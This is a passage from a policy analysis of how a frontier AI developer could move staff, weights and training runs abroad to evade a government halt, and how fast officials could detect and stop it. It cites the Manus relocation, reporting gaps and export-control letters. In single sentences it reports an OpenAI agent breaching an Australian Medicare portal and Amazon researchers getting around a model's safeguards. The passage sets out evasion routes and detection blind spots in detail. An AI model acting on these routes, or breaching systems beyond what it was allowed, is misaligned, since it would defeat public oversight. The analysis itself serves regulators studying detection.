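In a classic study from the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded from published descriptions alone. Every working laser came from a group in contact with people who had already built one. In a later case, Western physicists failed for about 20 years to match a Moscow group's measurements of how long sapphire crystals vibrate. They succeeded in 1999, after working alongside a member of the Moscow group.

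Chip manufacturing shows that sending people can solve the problem. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona by about a year, blaming a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan, and in late 2024 Bloomberg reported that the factory was producing a slightly higher share of usable chips than comparable factories in Taiwan.

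AI training is easier to transfer than a laser or a chip factory because much of it is code, settings and logs. The best evidence comes from experienced researchers who left one company and started again at another.

| New team | Start | First notable model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff | Early 2021 | 52 billion parameters, December 2021 | About 11 months |
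| Mistral, founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind staff | April 2023 | 7 billion parameters, September 2023 | 5 months |
| xAI, with founders from several developers | July 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | 4 months |
| Microsoft AI, which hired most of Inflection's staff | March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | 17 months |

These teams had to write new code, and all but Microsoft's had to find money and chips. Microsoft's team had existing products to run, which may explain some of its 17 months. A relocating team would bring its code and a half-trained model, so it should be faster. But the table may understate the time needed, because none of these first models was the best of its day and teams that failed aren't included.

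The cases suggest that a developer can restart training without most of its staff, but needs people who have done it before. If a company sent 40 engineers and none understood its storage system, one storage fault could stop the run for days.

### Running the cluster from home

Engineers usually work on training clusters over a network, and the data center's own technicians replace broken parts. A team in San Francisco can therefore run a cluster in Abu Dhabi much as it would run one in Texas. The 12-hour time difference in winter would even help a team with people in both places, since each group could work while the other slept.

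Remote work avoids the delays caused by visas and house moves. A few engineers might still visit during bring-up, when it helps to be near the machines and the people who maintain them.

Staff who stay in their home country remain subject to its government's orders. Working remotely on a foreign run could be lawful if an order covers only computing on American soil, but if it covers the company's training anywhere, each employee who logs in may be helping to break it. American rules on sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals could also limit which colleagues may take part.

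A developer could start the run remotely and move people later, so visas would not delay the start of training. They would, however, determine how soon the project could run without staff in its original country.

### Visas

The likely host countries all want skilled technical workers and have fast immigration routes for them. The processing times below are the governments' usual or target times for complete applications, except those for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are rough estimates.

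| Host | Main route | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Work permit and residence visa | 1 to 4 weeks | A local employer and a medical test. A ten-year "golden visa" is open to well-paid specialists |
| Saudi Arabia | Work visa or premium residency | 3 to 10 weeks | A local employer, or proof of special talent |
| Singapore | Employment Pass | 10 business days | A salary of at least S$5,600 a month, more for older workers, and usually a points test |
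| United Kingdom | Skilled Worker visa | 3 weeks from abroad, or about a week with a priority fee | A licensed employer, a minimum salary and English |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream | 10 business days for the employer's approval, then about 2 weeks for the permit | A job on the skills list or a referral |
| Japan | Highly Skilled Professional | About 10 days for a certificate, then about a week for the visa | Enough points for education, experience and pay |

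Frontier developers' staff would easily meet the salary conditions, so it matters more whether the employer has a sponsor license. Getting one in Britain may take up to eight weeks, but a company with a London office probably has one already. Canada lets some American professionals apply for a work permit at the border under the North American trade agreement and get an answer the same day.

Governments can process applications in parallel, so 50 visas need not take much longer than one. Allowing for paperwork and travel, a core team could be at work in most of these countries three to eight weeks after the decision. The 30 days in the first section's invented example is therefore reasonable if the host government is neutral. A government that wanted the project could approve people in days, but one that feared American retaliation could leave the applications unanswered.

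Families take longer to move because they need a home, schools and often a job for the engineer's partner. Engineers may therefore accept a three-month assignment much sooner than a permanent move.

### Staff who already live abroad

Google has the least need to move anyone. Google DeepMind, its AI research division, is headquartered in London and has research groups in Zurich, Paris and other cities. Google could probably staff a training run abroad entirely with people who already live outside the United States.

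OpenAI and Anthropic have smaller research groups in Europe. OpenAI said in February 2026 that London would become its largest research center outside the United States, and Anthropic has researchers in London and Zurich. Many of their other foreign offices mainly sell and support products. A research office may not have people who can run a large cluster, because developers tend to keep that work close to headquarters.

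Small offices can also lose key staff quickly. OpenAI opened one in Zurich in late 2024 with three well-known researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three the following summer.

Few of these researchers live near the largest foreign clusters, in the Gulf and Malaysia, but they can work remotely too. OpenAI also has an office in Singapore, close to the Johor site. Staff in London or Singapore would still work for an American company, so a US government order to the company would reach them. But the government would have less power over them personally, particularly if they were not American citizens.

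### Whether people would go

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how quickly a team can threaten to leave together. The board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to all of them, unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, and nobody had to move to Microsoft.

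Moving to Microsoft would have been easy compared with moving abroad. Staff could have kept their homes, and their partners could have kept their jobs. Microsoft already supplied the chips OpenAI trained on, and it offered to match employees' pay. Even holders of H-1B visas can normally start work for a new employer as soon as it files the paperwork. Business Insider reported the following month that many employees had not wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign the letter. The letter is strong evidence of how fast a few hundred people can coordinate, but little evidence of how many would emigrate.

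No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover whether frontier developers' staff would follow their employer abroad. The closest is a poll of *Nature* readers, published in March 2025, in which about 75 percent of more than 1,600 scientists said they were considering leaving the United States. Those readers chose to respond, worked in many fields and were reacting to cuts in research funding. Data on whether researchers actually leave is more informative. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment study published in December 2025.

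Russian technology workers had much stronger reasons to leave in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 of them, around a tenth of the total, had left that year. About 80 percent of those who left still worked for Russian companies. Thousands of people can therefore leave within weeks and keep working, but most of Russia's technology workers stayed despite the war and the threat of conscription.

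Leicht thinks people who talk of attracting Anthropic to Europe put too much weight on engineers' taste in cities and too little on computing and capital. Staff who own shares would have reason to hesitate, since defying the government could make those shares worth much less. Some staff might also agree with the order to halt. Anthropic's leaders have themselves called for slower development, and employees who joined for safety reasons might resign or object publicly rather than help evade it.

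A project might not need most of its staff to move, though. If a company has 300 people who could do the core work and 15 percent agree to move within a month, those 45 are enough for one training run. If 15 percent of a 1,500-person research program moved, those 225 people could continue some of its work but would fall behind competitors.

### Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, is the closest real case of an AI company moving its people away from a government's control. Its founders started the parent company, Butterfly Effect, in Beijing in 2022 and registered a Singapore company in August 2023, according to *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (zhangxinyue, 2025). They launched Manus in March 2025 to great excitement.

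Staying in China had become harder because American rules restricted investment in Chinese AI companies and sales of the best chips to them. In May 2025, the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The founders reportedly moved to Singapore the same month, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. On June 18, one of them, Zhang Tao, said publicly that the headquarters was now there.

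By July 8, more than 40 core technical staff had moved and the company was offering severance pay to the rest. zhangxinyue's wording suggests about 120 people remained in China after the transfers, while City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* counts the 40 among the 120. So between a quarter and a third of the staff moved in about two months.

Manus did not ask Chinese regulators for approval, according to *China orders Meta to unwind US2 billion buy of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The government did not publicly object until Meta bought the company in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. On January 8, 2026, six months after news of the transfers, China's commerce ministry announced an investigation.

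In March, officials summoned two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. The officials questioned the two men about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale.

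By then the order was hard to carry out. Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and investors had received their money (Gordon, 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). In June, Meta cut Manus off from its data systems while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, eventually paid Meta $2 billion, according to market sources cited by Caixin (2026, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*). Manus became independent again on September 1, 127 days after the order.

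The travel ban seems to have been meant to secure that result. On August 17, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift the ban now that the sale was being reversed. Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon.

In October Manus raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that in June Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a stock listing in Hong Kong. Its annualized revenue had reportedly grown from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million.

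China therefore reversed the sale, but the company remained based in Singapore and kept working and growing throughout. The law firm O'Melveny concludes that a new headquarters does not free a company from Chinese scrutiny if its technology, founders or research began in China. It points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company, which let officials disregard the legal structure.

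Manus was much easier to move than a frontier developer would be because it built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training run to restart and no cluster to find. Its move is good evidence that a few dozen engineers can change countries in about two months. It is weaker evidence about how fast a government can respond, because Manus moved openly and China apparently saw no need to act until an American company bought it. China's strongest leverage was over the founders themselves, who lived abroad but went to Beijing when officials called them. They might not have gone if they had expected to be kept there.

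### China's limits on travel

China has since tried to control departures in advance. In March 2025 it only advised AI executives against traveling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval for any trip abroad.

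Chinese officials decide whose travel to restrict by strategic value rather than seniority or employer, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*. A junior engineer who knows how to keep a large training run stable could therefore be restricted when a vice president is not. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the limits as informal and says that companies ask researchers to hand over their passports. All these accounts rely on the same Bloomberg report and its anonymous sources, so they don't confirm one another, though the treatment of the Manus founders makes them easier to believe.

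China's regulation on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). It forbids investors from using foreign projects to transfer technology whose export China bans. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* explains that "transfer" includes sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, and giving guidance or training across borders. A company can do these things with authorization if China restricts the technology but does not ban it, according to Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations*.

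The regulation treats an engineer's skill, or tacit knowledge, as something a company can export. It also covers guidance over a video call, so a company could not avoid it by keeping staff at home. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, advises Western countries against copying these controls and recommends better funding and targeted research security. These measures would give people reasons to stay, but they wouldn't stop a determined team from leaving within a month.

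### Whether AI agents can replace the people who would move

AI agents don't need visas, and a developer can run many copies of one at any site that holds the model. If agents took over enough routine monitoring that only one person had to be on duty instead of four, the 20-person rota would shrink to about 5.

Agents would probably save less labor in the first weeks, when the cluster is new and unusual failures are common. A bad decision then, such as continuing a run after its numbers have gone wrong, can waste days of work on tens of thousands of chips, so a developer would want experienced people to check important decisions. People also have to negotiate with the cluster's owner and deal with the host government. With good agents, 10 to 30 people might do the work of the 30 to 80 estimated above for a new operator's cluster.

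Agents may also reduce tacit knowledge, because they leave a record of every command they try, whereas an engineer may fix a fault without telling anyone how. As agents do more of the work, more of a developer's experience ends up in files that the developer can copy abroad. New research still depends more on people's judgment about what to try next, so agents help more with moving a single training run than with moving a whole research program.

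Restrictions on moving staff abroad will probably become somewhat less effective as AI agents improve. Even if a government kept every senior engineer in the country, a few staff abroad could manage a training run with agents' help. Controls on chips and models would be more effective.

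## How soon a government would notice

If a developer moved its whole research program abroad, outsiders would probably see signs well before training started there. If it moved one training run to a foreign site it already used, outsiders might see no sign until after training had resumed. In both cases the developer and its cloud company would know from the first day, so how soon a government notices depends largely on what they are required to report.

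### The signs and who sees them

The table lists the main signs, roughly from earliest to latest. Lead times are measured from each sign to the first useful training abroad, and are judgments based on the durations in earlier sections.

| Sign | Who sees it first | Usual lead time | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power supply and construction abroad | Utilities, planning offices, satellite analysts | 1 to 3 years | Demand from customers in the region |
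| Large foreign computing contracts and financing | Cloud companies, lenders, lawyers | 1 month to 2 years | Ordinary growth |
| Chip shipments and license applications | Chip makers, customs, export officials | 1 to 6 months | New capacity for customers |
| New foreign subsidiaries | Company registers, banks | 1 to 6 months | A sales office, or taxes |
| Staff transfers | Immigration offices, colleagues | 2 to 8 weeks | A new research office |
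| Copying of checkpoints | The developer's security staff, the cloud company | Hours to weeks | Backups |
| A fall in use of domestic clusters | The cloud company, the utility | None | A finished run, or maintenance |

A government could easily see the early signs of a move, but they are weak evidence because the largest developers are all adding computing abroad for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's contract in Malaysia and its site in Abu Dhabi would look the same whether or not the company planned to move a training run there. The later signs are more specific, but few people outside the companies can see them. Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint abroad would not stand out in a submarine cable's traffic, though it should immediately trigger the developer's own limits on outgoing data.

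If a government ordered a halt to training at home, idle domestic clusters would be almost useless as a sign of relocation. They would be idle whether the developer was obeying the order or moving its training abroad, so officials would learn more from watching its foreign chips.

A grid operator might recognize a large pretraining run from its power use. In pretraining, thousands of chips pause and restart together, and Meta reported that this made its data center's power draw jump by tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. Power draw changes more gradually when a data center is serving customers. However, newer sites often smooth out the jumps to protect the grid. Reinforcement learning would be much harder to recognize this way because most of it looks like serving customers.

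A move to a site the developer already uses would produce few of these signs. The only new ones would be the copying and the change in how the chips are used, and both would happen within days of the restart.

### False alarms

Suppose that 1 percent of developers are preparing to move. A certain sign, such as a large new contract abroad, appears in 90 percent of those cases and in 20 percent of the others. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a developer showing the sign is preparing to move:

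0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.043, or about 4 percent

If 10 of 1,000 developers are preparing to relocate training, and the warning sign appears in 9 of them and in 198 of the other 990, then only 9 of the 207 developers flagged are preparing to relocate.

A 20 percent false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a government that had to watch thousands of companies, but there are perhaps ten frontier developers. About two innocent ones would show the sign at any time, and officials could ask both for an explanation. False alarms matter much more if the government's next step is costly, such as closing a data center.

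The starting probability also depends on circumstances. A developer has little reason to move its training before a government threatens to restrict it. If an order to halt raised the share of developers preparing to move from 1 percent to 20 percent, a developer showing the same sign would have a 53 percent chance of being one of them.

### Combining signs

Odds make it easier to combine several signs. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. The sign above is 4.5 times as common among developers that are preparing as among those that are not (0.9 / 0.2), so it multiplies the odds by 4.5. Each further sign of the same strength multiplies them by 4.5 again, if the signs are independent.

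| Independent signs | Odds of preparing to move | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None observed yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 4.5 to 99 | 4% |
| 2 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 3 | 91 to 99 | 48% |
| 4 | 410 to 99 | 81% |

In practice, the signs are rarely independent. A developer that expands in Asia for ordinary reasons will sign contracts, register a subsidiary and transfer staff there. Suppose that 20 percent of innocent developers are expanding and show all three signs, while the rest show none. If 90 percent of the developers preparing to move also show all three, the second and third signs add no information. The probability that a developer with all three signs is preparing to move stays at 4 percent, whereas multiplying the odds as if the signs were independent would have given 48 percent.

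Officials therefore gain more from one sign with few innocent explanations than from several that ordinary growth also produces. If a sign appears in half of real cases but only 1 percent of others, it multiplies the odds by 50 and by itself raises the probability from 1 percent to 34 percent. An urgent request from a developer under a halt for 32,500 chips in one block abroad might be such a sign. A government would learn of the request only if one of the cloud companies the developer approached passed it on.

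### Duties to report

No American law in force appears to require a developer to report moving a training run to another country, though several laws require reports on related matters.

| Duty | Who receives the report | Timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A planned move is not an incident |
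| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours for safety incidents | The same |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | 2 weeks after the developer knows that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | A run that moves after the developer has reported it |
| US securities rules | Investors and the public | 4 business days for some major contracts, otherwise mostly quarterly | Contracts too small or routine to count |
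| Reports on chips sent to five countries | The US Commerce Department | Monthly | Chips already abroad, and what any of the chips do |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer could mention a foreign site in these summaries, but the law does not require it. Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach.

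The European duty comes closest to an early warning, because it applies as soon as a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. But the developer notifies the European Commission, not the US government, and the notice identifies the model without giving the training location. The duty is also meant for models that the developer intends to offer in the EU. A separate European rule requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, but only once a year and only for sites in the EU.

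Securities filings can reveal very large contracts. In June 2025 Oracle disclosed a cloud deal that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year. It did not name the customer, but reporters identified it as OpenAI within weeks. A contract for a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much smaller, at about $400 million, so the buyer and seller might not have to disclose it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, introduced the chip reports in a November 2026 rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or parents if the shipments are reported. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must report them, according to Morrison Foerster's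 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Gayed's investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), dates the first monthly reporting cycle to December 1.

If a report covers one calendar month and arrives when the month ends, officials learn of a shipment about 15 days after it happens, on average. That is soon enough to be useful, because new chips take weeks to install and test. The reports should show the Commerce Department which American companies are building up capacity in places such as Johor. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when an Australian company such as Firmus runs a site for OpenAI, but if it does not, the department would learn of the chips from a license application.

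The system covers new hardware much better than changes in how existing hardware is used. Nobody has to file a report when a developer switches chips in Malaysia from serving customers to training. The five countries also don't include Norway, Japan or Britain. Shipments to the UAE and Saudi Arabia need licenses under other provisions.

Renting computing abroad does not normally create an export record either. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power remotely is not an export. The new rule narrows that position for Chinese customers but not for American ones. It also removes a general license requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced models, which the government had never enforced. A developer can copy weights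 abroad without applying for permission unless officials have placed controls on that particular model, as they did with one of Anthropic's in June 2026.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a more direct reporting duty. American companies would have reported every quarter on very large computing clusters and on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP that they had under way or planned within six months. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

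### Satellites, customer checks and chip tracking

Satellite images are best at showing construction. Analysts can measure buildings, count rooftop cooling units to estimate power, and compare images from different months to judge progress. Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements. Commercial satellites photograph most of the world's land almost daily, but the sharp images that analysts need are less frequent. Epoch AI's latest image of the Abu Dhabi site was a year old in November 2026.

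A government can order newer satellite images, but even a perfect image would not show who was using the chips. Epoch AI knows the size of the Johor site but not who owns its hardware. Satellites are therefore most useful for listing foreign sites large enough for a frontier training run. Officials can then ask the sites' owners about their tenants.

Cloud companies have much better information. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) notes that providers already record customers' identities, the hardware they reserve, network traffic and energy use, but that arrangements for sharing this information with authorities are only partly in place.

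The November rule requires data centers to check customers more carefully for Chinese ownership. It applies once a customer with such ownership gets more than 12 million units of what the Commerce Department calls total processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs more than 40 times as many chips, so checks at that level would easily cover it. But an American developer's subsidiary would pass because its owner is American. The government could close this gap fairly easily by requiring providers to report large customers owned by a company under a halt.

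Another proposal is to verify where each chip is. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, assesses how practical and costly this would be for catching smugglers. One approach measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This would help if chips left a data center unexpectedly, but it would not detect a developer starting to use chips already in Malaysia, because those chips would still be where their owner had said they were.

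### Employees who report a move

An employee can tell officials things that satellite images and customs records don't show, such as which model is training and why. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who report serious dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who restarts training runs, or a technician at a foreign data center, might be the first to notice a move but not be covered.

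California's general labor law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. That protection should apply to most of a California developer's staff if an order made the move illegal, but probably would not apply under a voluntary pause. Employees also need to know that they are allowed to report a move. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to US securities regulators that the company's agreements had discouraged staff from contacting authorities, and OpenAI said it had already changed its terms.

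### How long detection has taken

Recent cases suggest that governments often learn of serious problems months late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear of it until September, so the delay was two to four months.

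SB 53 would probably not have shortened the delay. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor. A breach by an AI agent is also different from a decision by a company's leaders to move training abroad. But the case shows that important information can stay inside a developer for months, even when it involves a friendly government's own data.

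Chip smuggling is more relevant in one respect, because it involves deliberate concealment. Public allegations through 2025 cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from alleged diversions and corrects for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

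The first method assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of the smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. Epoch AI based this partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent, so it is an informed assumption rather than a measured rate for chips. The market evidence makes a large hidden trade more likely, but it also depends on guesses about how much each seller handles.

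If the median is right, smugglers moved 20 times as many chips as are needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But they sold many of the chips in small lots to many buyers, which is harder to spot than one large cluster. Repeated crimes are also easier to detect, because catching a smuggler once can expose earlier shipments. A developer may move only once, and discovering the move afterwards would not stop the training.

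The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how long it can take to investigate a known suspect. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China.

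The official dates come from a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
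| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation |
| November 16, 2026 | The two departments publish this timeline |

The inspection came 5 to 18 months after the investigation began, depending on when in 2024 it started. No charges had been made public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore's police found no offense but warned the chief executive and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

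Some of this delay may have had little to do with detection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted the Commerce Department's inquiry before the Justice Department took it over. What Nvidia, the seller, knew is also in dispute. Its chief executive told Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China without its knowledge, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). A Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia.

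The dates when cases become public can also make officials look slower than they were. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to one suspected front company long before prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro in the same case. Prosecutors need proof of a crime, but officials who suspect that a developer is moving could question it or its cloud company on much weaker evidence. The smuggling cases are therefore a better guide to how long it takes to prove a crime than to how soon officials would become suspicious.

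### Whether a mass departure could stay secret

The usual reply to these examples is that a frontier developer could not leave quietly. Reporters, investors and competitors watch these companies far more closely than they watched Megaspeed, and a departure would involve hundreds of families, new offices and billions of dollars in contracts. OpenAI's staff could not have kept their November 2023 threat to leave the company private for even a day.

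A simple calculation supports this for a large move. Suppose each person who knows about it has the same small chance, *p*, of telling an official or a reporter within a month, and each decides independently. If *n* people know, the chance that nobody tells in that month is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of telling | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
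| 80 | 45% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

A research program of 500 to 2,000 people would therefore almost certainly become known within weeks. The argument is much weaker for a single training run at an existing site, which might need 10 to 20 people, most of whom could work from their usual desks. Others would probably find out, including managers and the cloud company's staff, but there would be no mass departure for a government to notice.

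Developers have also kept training runs private before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did not announce it until March 2023, although it credited about 280 people with the work. Rumors circulated in the meantime, but few outsiders knew what the model could do. Those employees had no strong reason to tell anyone, whereas staff who believed their company was breaking a safety order would have one, so 5 percent may be more accurate than 1 percent in that case.

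A leak also helps only if somebody is ready to act on it. Manus announced its move to Singapore, and China did not start investigating until six months later.

### Estimates

These ranges measure the time from the start of a move until officials have credible information that it is under way. They assume the government has already ordered a halt and is looking for evasion. The last column also assumes that both the developer and its cloud company must promptly report any large training job the developer runs abroad.

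| Move | Current duties to report | With a direct duty |
|---|---|---|
| One run, to a foreign site the developer already uses | 1 week to 4 months | 1 to 3 days |
| One run, to a new operator's cluster | 2 to 10 weeks | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The whole research program | Up to 4 weeks | Up to 2 weeks |

The top of the first range comes from the Medicare delay. During the search for a new operator, more people could alert the government, but a duty to report would apply only once there was a contract or a job. In the first section's invented example, the government takes 25 days to notice, which is within both ranges for a single run. That would be a good result for a government that had to rely on leaks.

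A developer willing to defy a halt might also ignore a duty to report. Its cloud provider would have much less to gain from staying silent and would risk losing other business, so the duty would work best if it applied directly to the provider. The US government could enforce it domestically against American providers, but would need host governments' help to enforce it against independent foreign ones.

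## What a government can order, and how fast

Once they decide to act, American officials need only hours to order a single company to stop exporting something. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models the same evening. General rules take much longer. The department did not restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips until November 2026, four years after it restricted sales of the chips. It could adapt both measures to stop an American developer from training abroad, though it wrote neither for that purpose.

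### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that helps determine which countries require a license. Unlisted items can usually go anywhere except to embargoed countries, blacklisted organizations and certain military or weapons projects.

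| What a developer moves or uses | How export law treats it | When an American developer needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Listed goods, which stay under US control after they leave the country | For many destinations, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| Model weights | Probably technology, but no longer listed | For embargoed countries and a few banned users and uses, or if the government names the model |
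| Know-how | Technology, listed mainly where it concerns chips and other listed items | Rarely for training methods, often for advanced chip design |
| Rented chips in another country | A service, not an export | Normally never |

Technology can also be exported without leaving the United States. If a company in San Francisco gives an Indian engineer a controlled file, the law treats this as an export to India, because that is the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or green card holders, and the company needs a license only if sending the file to India would require one.

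Export law can restrict what people do as well as what they send. In October 2022, BIS barred Americans anywhere in the world from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a license. Within a week, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule could stop American engineers from working on a foreign training run. But the existing rule covers only weapons, military intelligence and advanced chipmaking in particular countries, so it would not normally apply to an American company's training run in Malaysia.

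### The control on model weights

For a time, the list included model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published under the Biden administration on January 15, 2025, created ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It made exceptions for close allies.

Companies had 120 days, until May 15, to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no one ever had to comply with the control on weights. That control, 4E091, stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, though some accounts describe the rule as repealed from May 13.

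There no longer seems to be a general control on exporting frontier model weights. Even the old control would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of them took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is below the old control's threshold.

The government can still control a named model by sending its developer an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that new regulations often have. BIS had used such letters for chips before. On August 26, 2022, six weeks before it published a general rule, BIS told Nvidia that the company needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

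The timing of a letter matters because weights can be copied abroad quickly. If a developer sent weights abroad without a license after receiving a letter, the export would be illegal. The EAR also forbid anyone who knows of such a violation to store, use or service the item, so a foreign data center that knowingly went on hosting the weights would be breaking American law too. If the weights left a day before the letter arrived, these prohibitions would not automatically apply, and the government would have to argue that a later step abroad needed a license. It might have a case if the developer switched the copy from serving customers to training, because the EAR also cover a change in an item's use within a foreign country. Nobody appears to have tested that argument on weights.

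### The June 2026 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable was the public version, with safeguards against its use for hacking. The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, then sent it an is-informed letter. The times below are Eastern and come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

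| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have found a way around Fable's safeguards |
| Friday, June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
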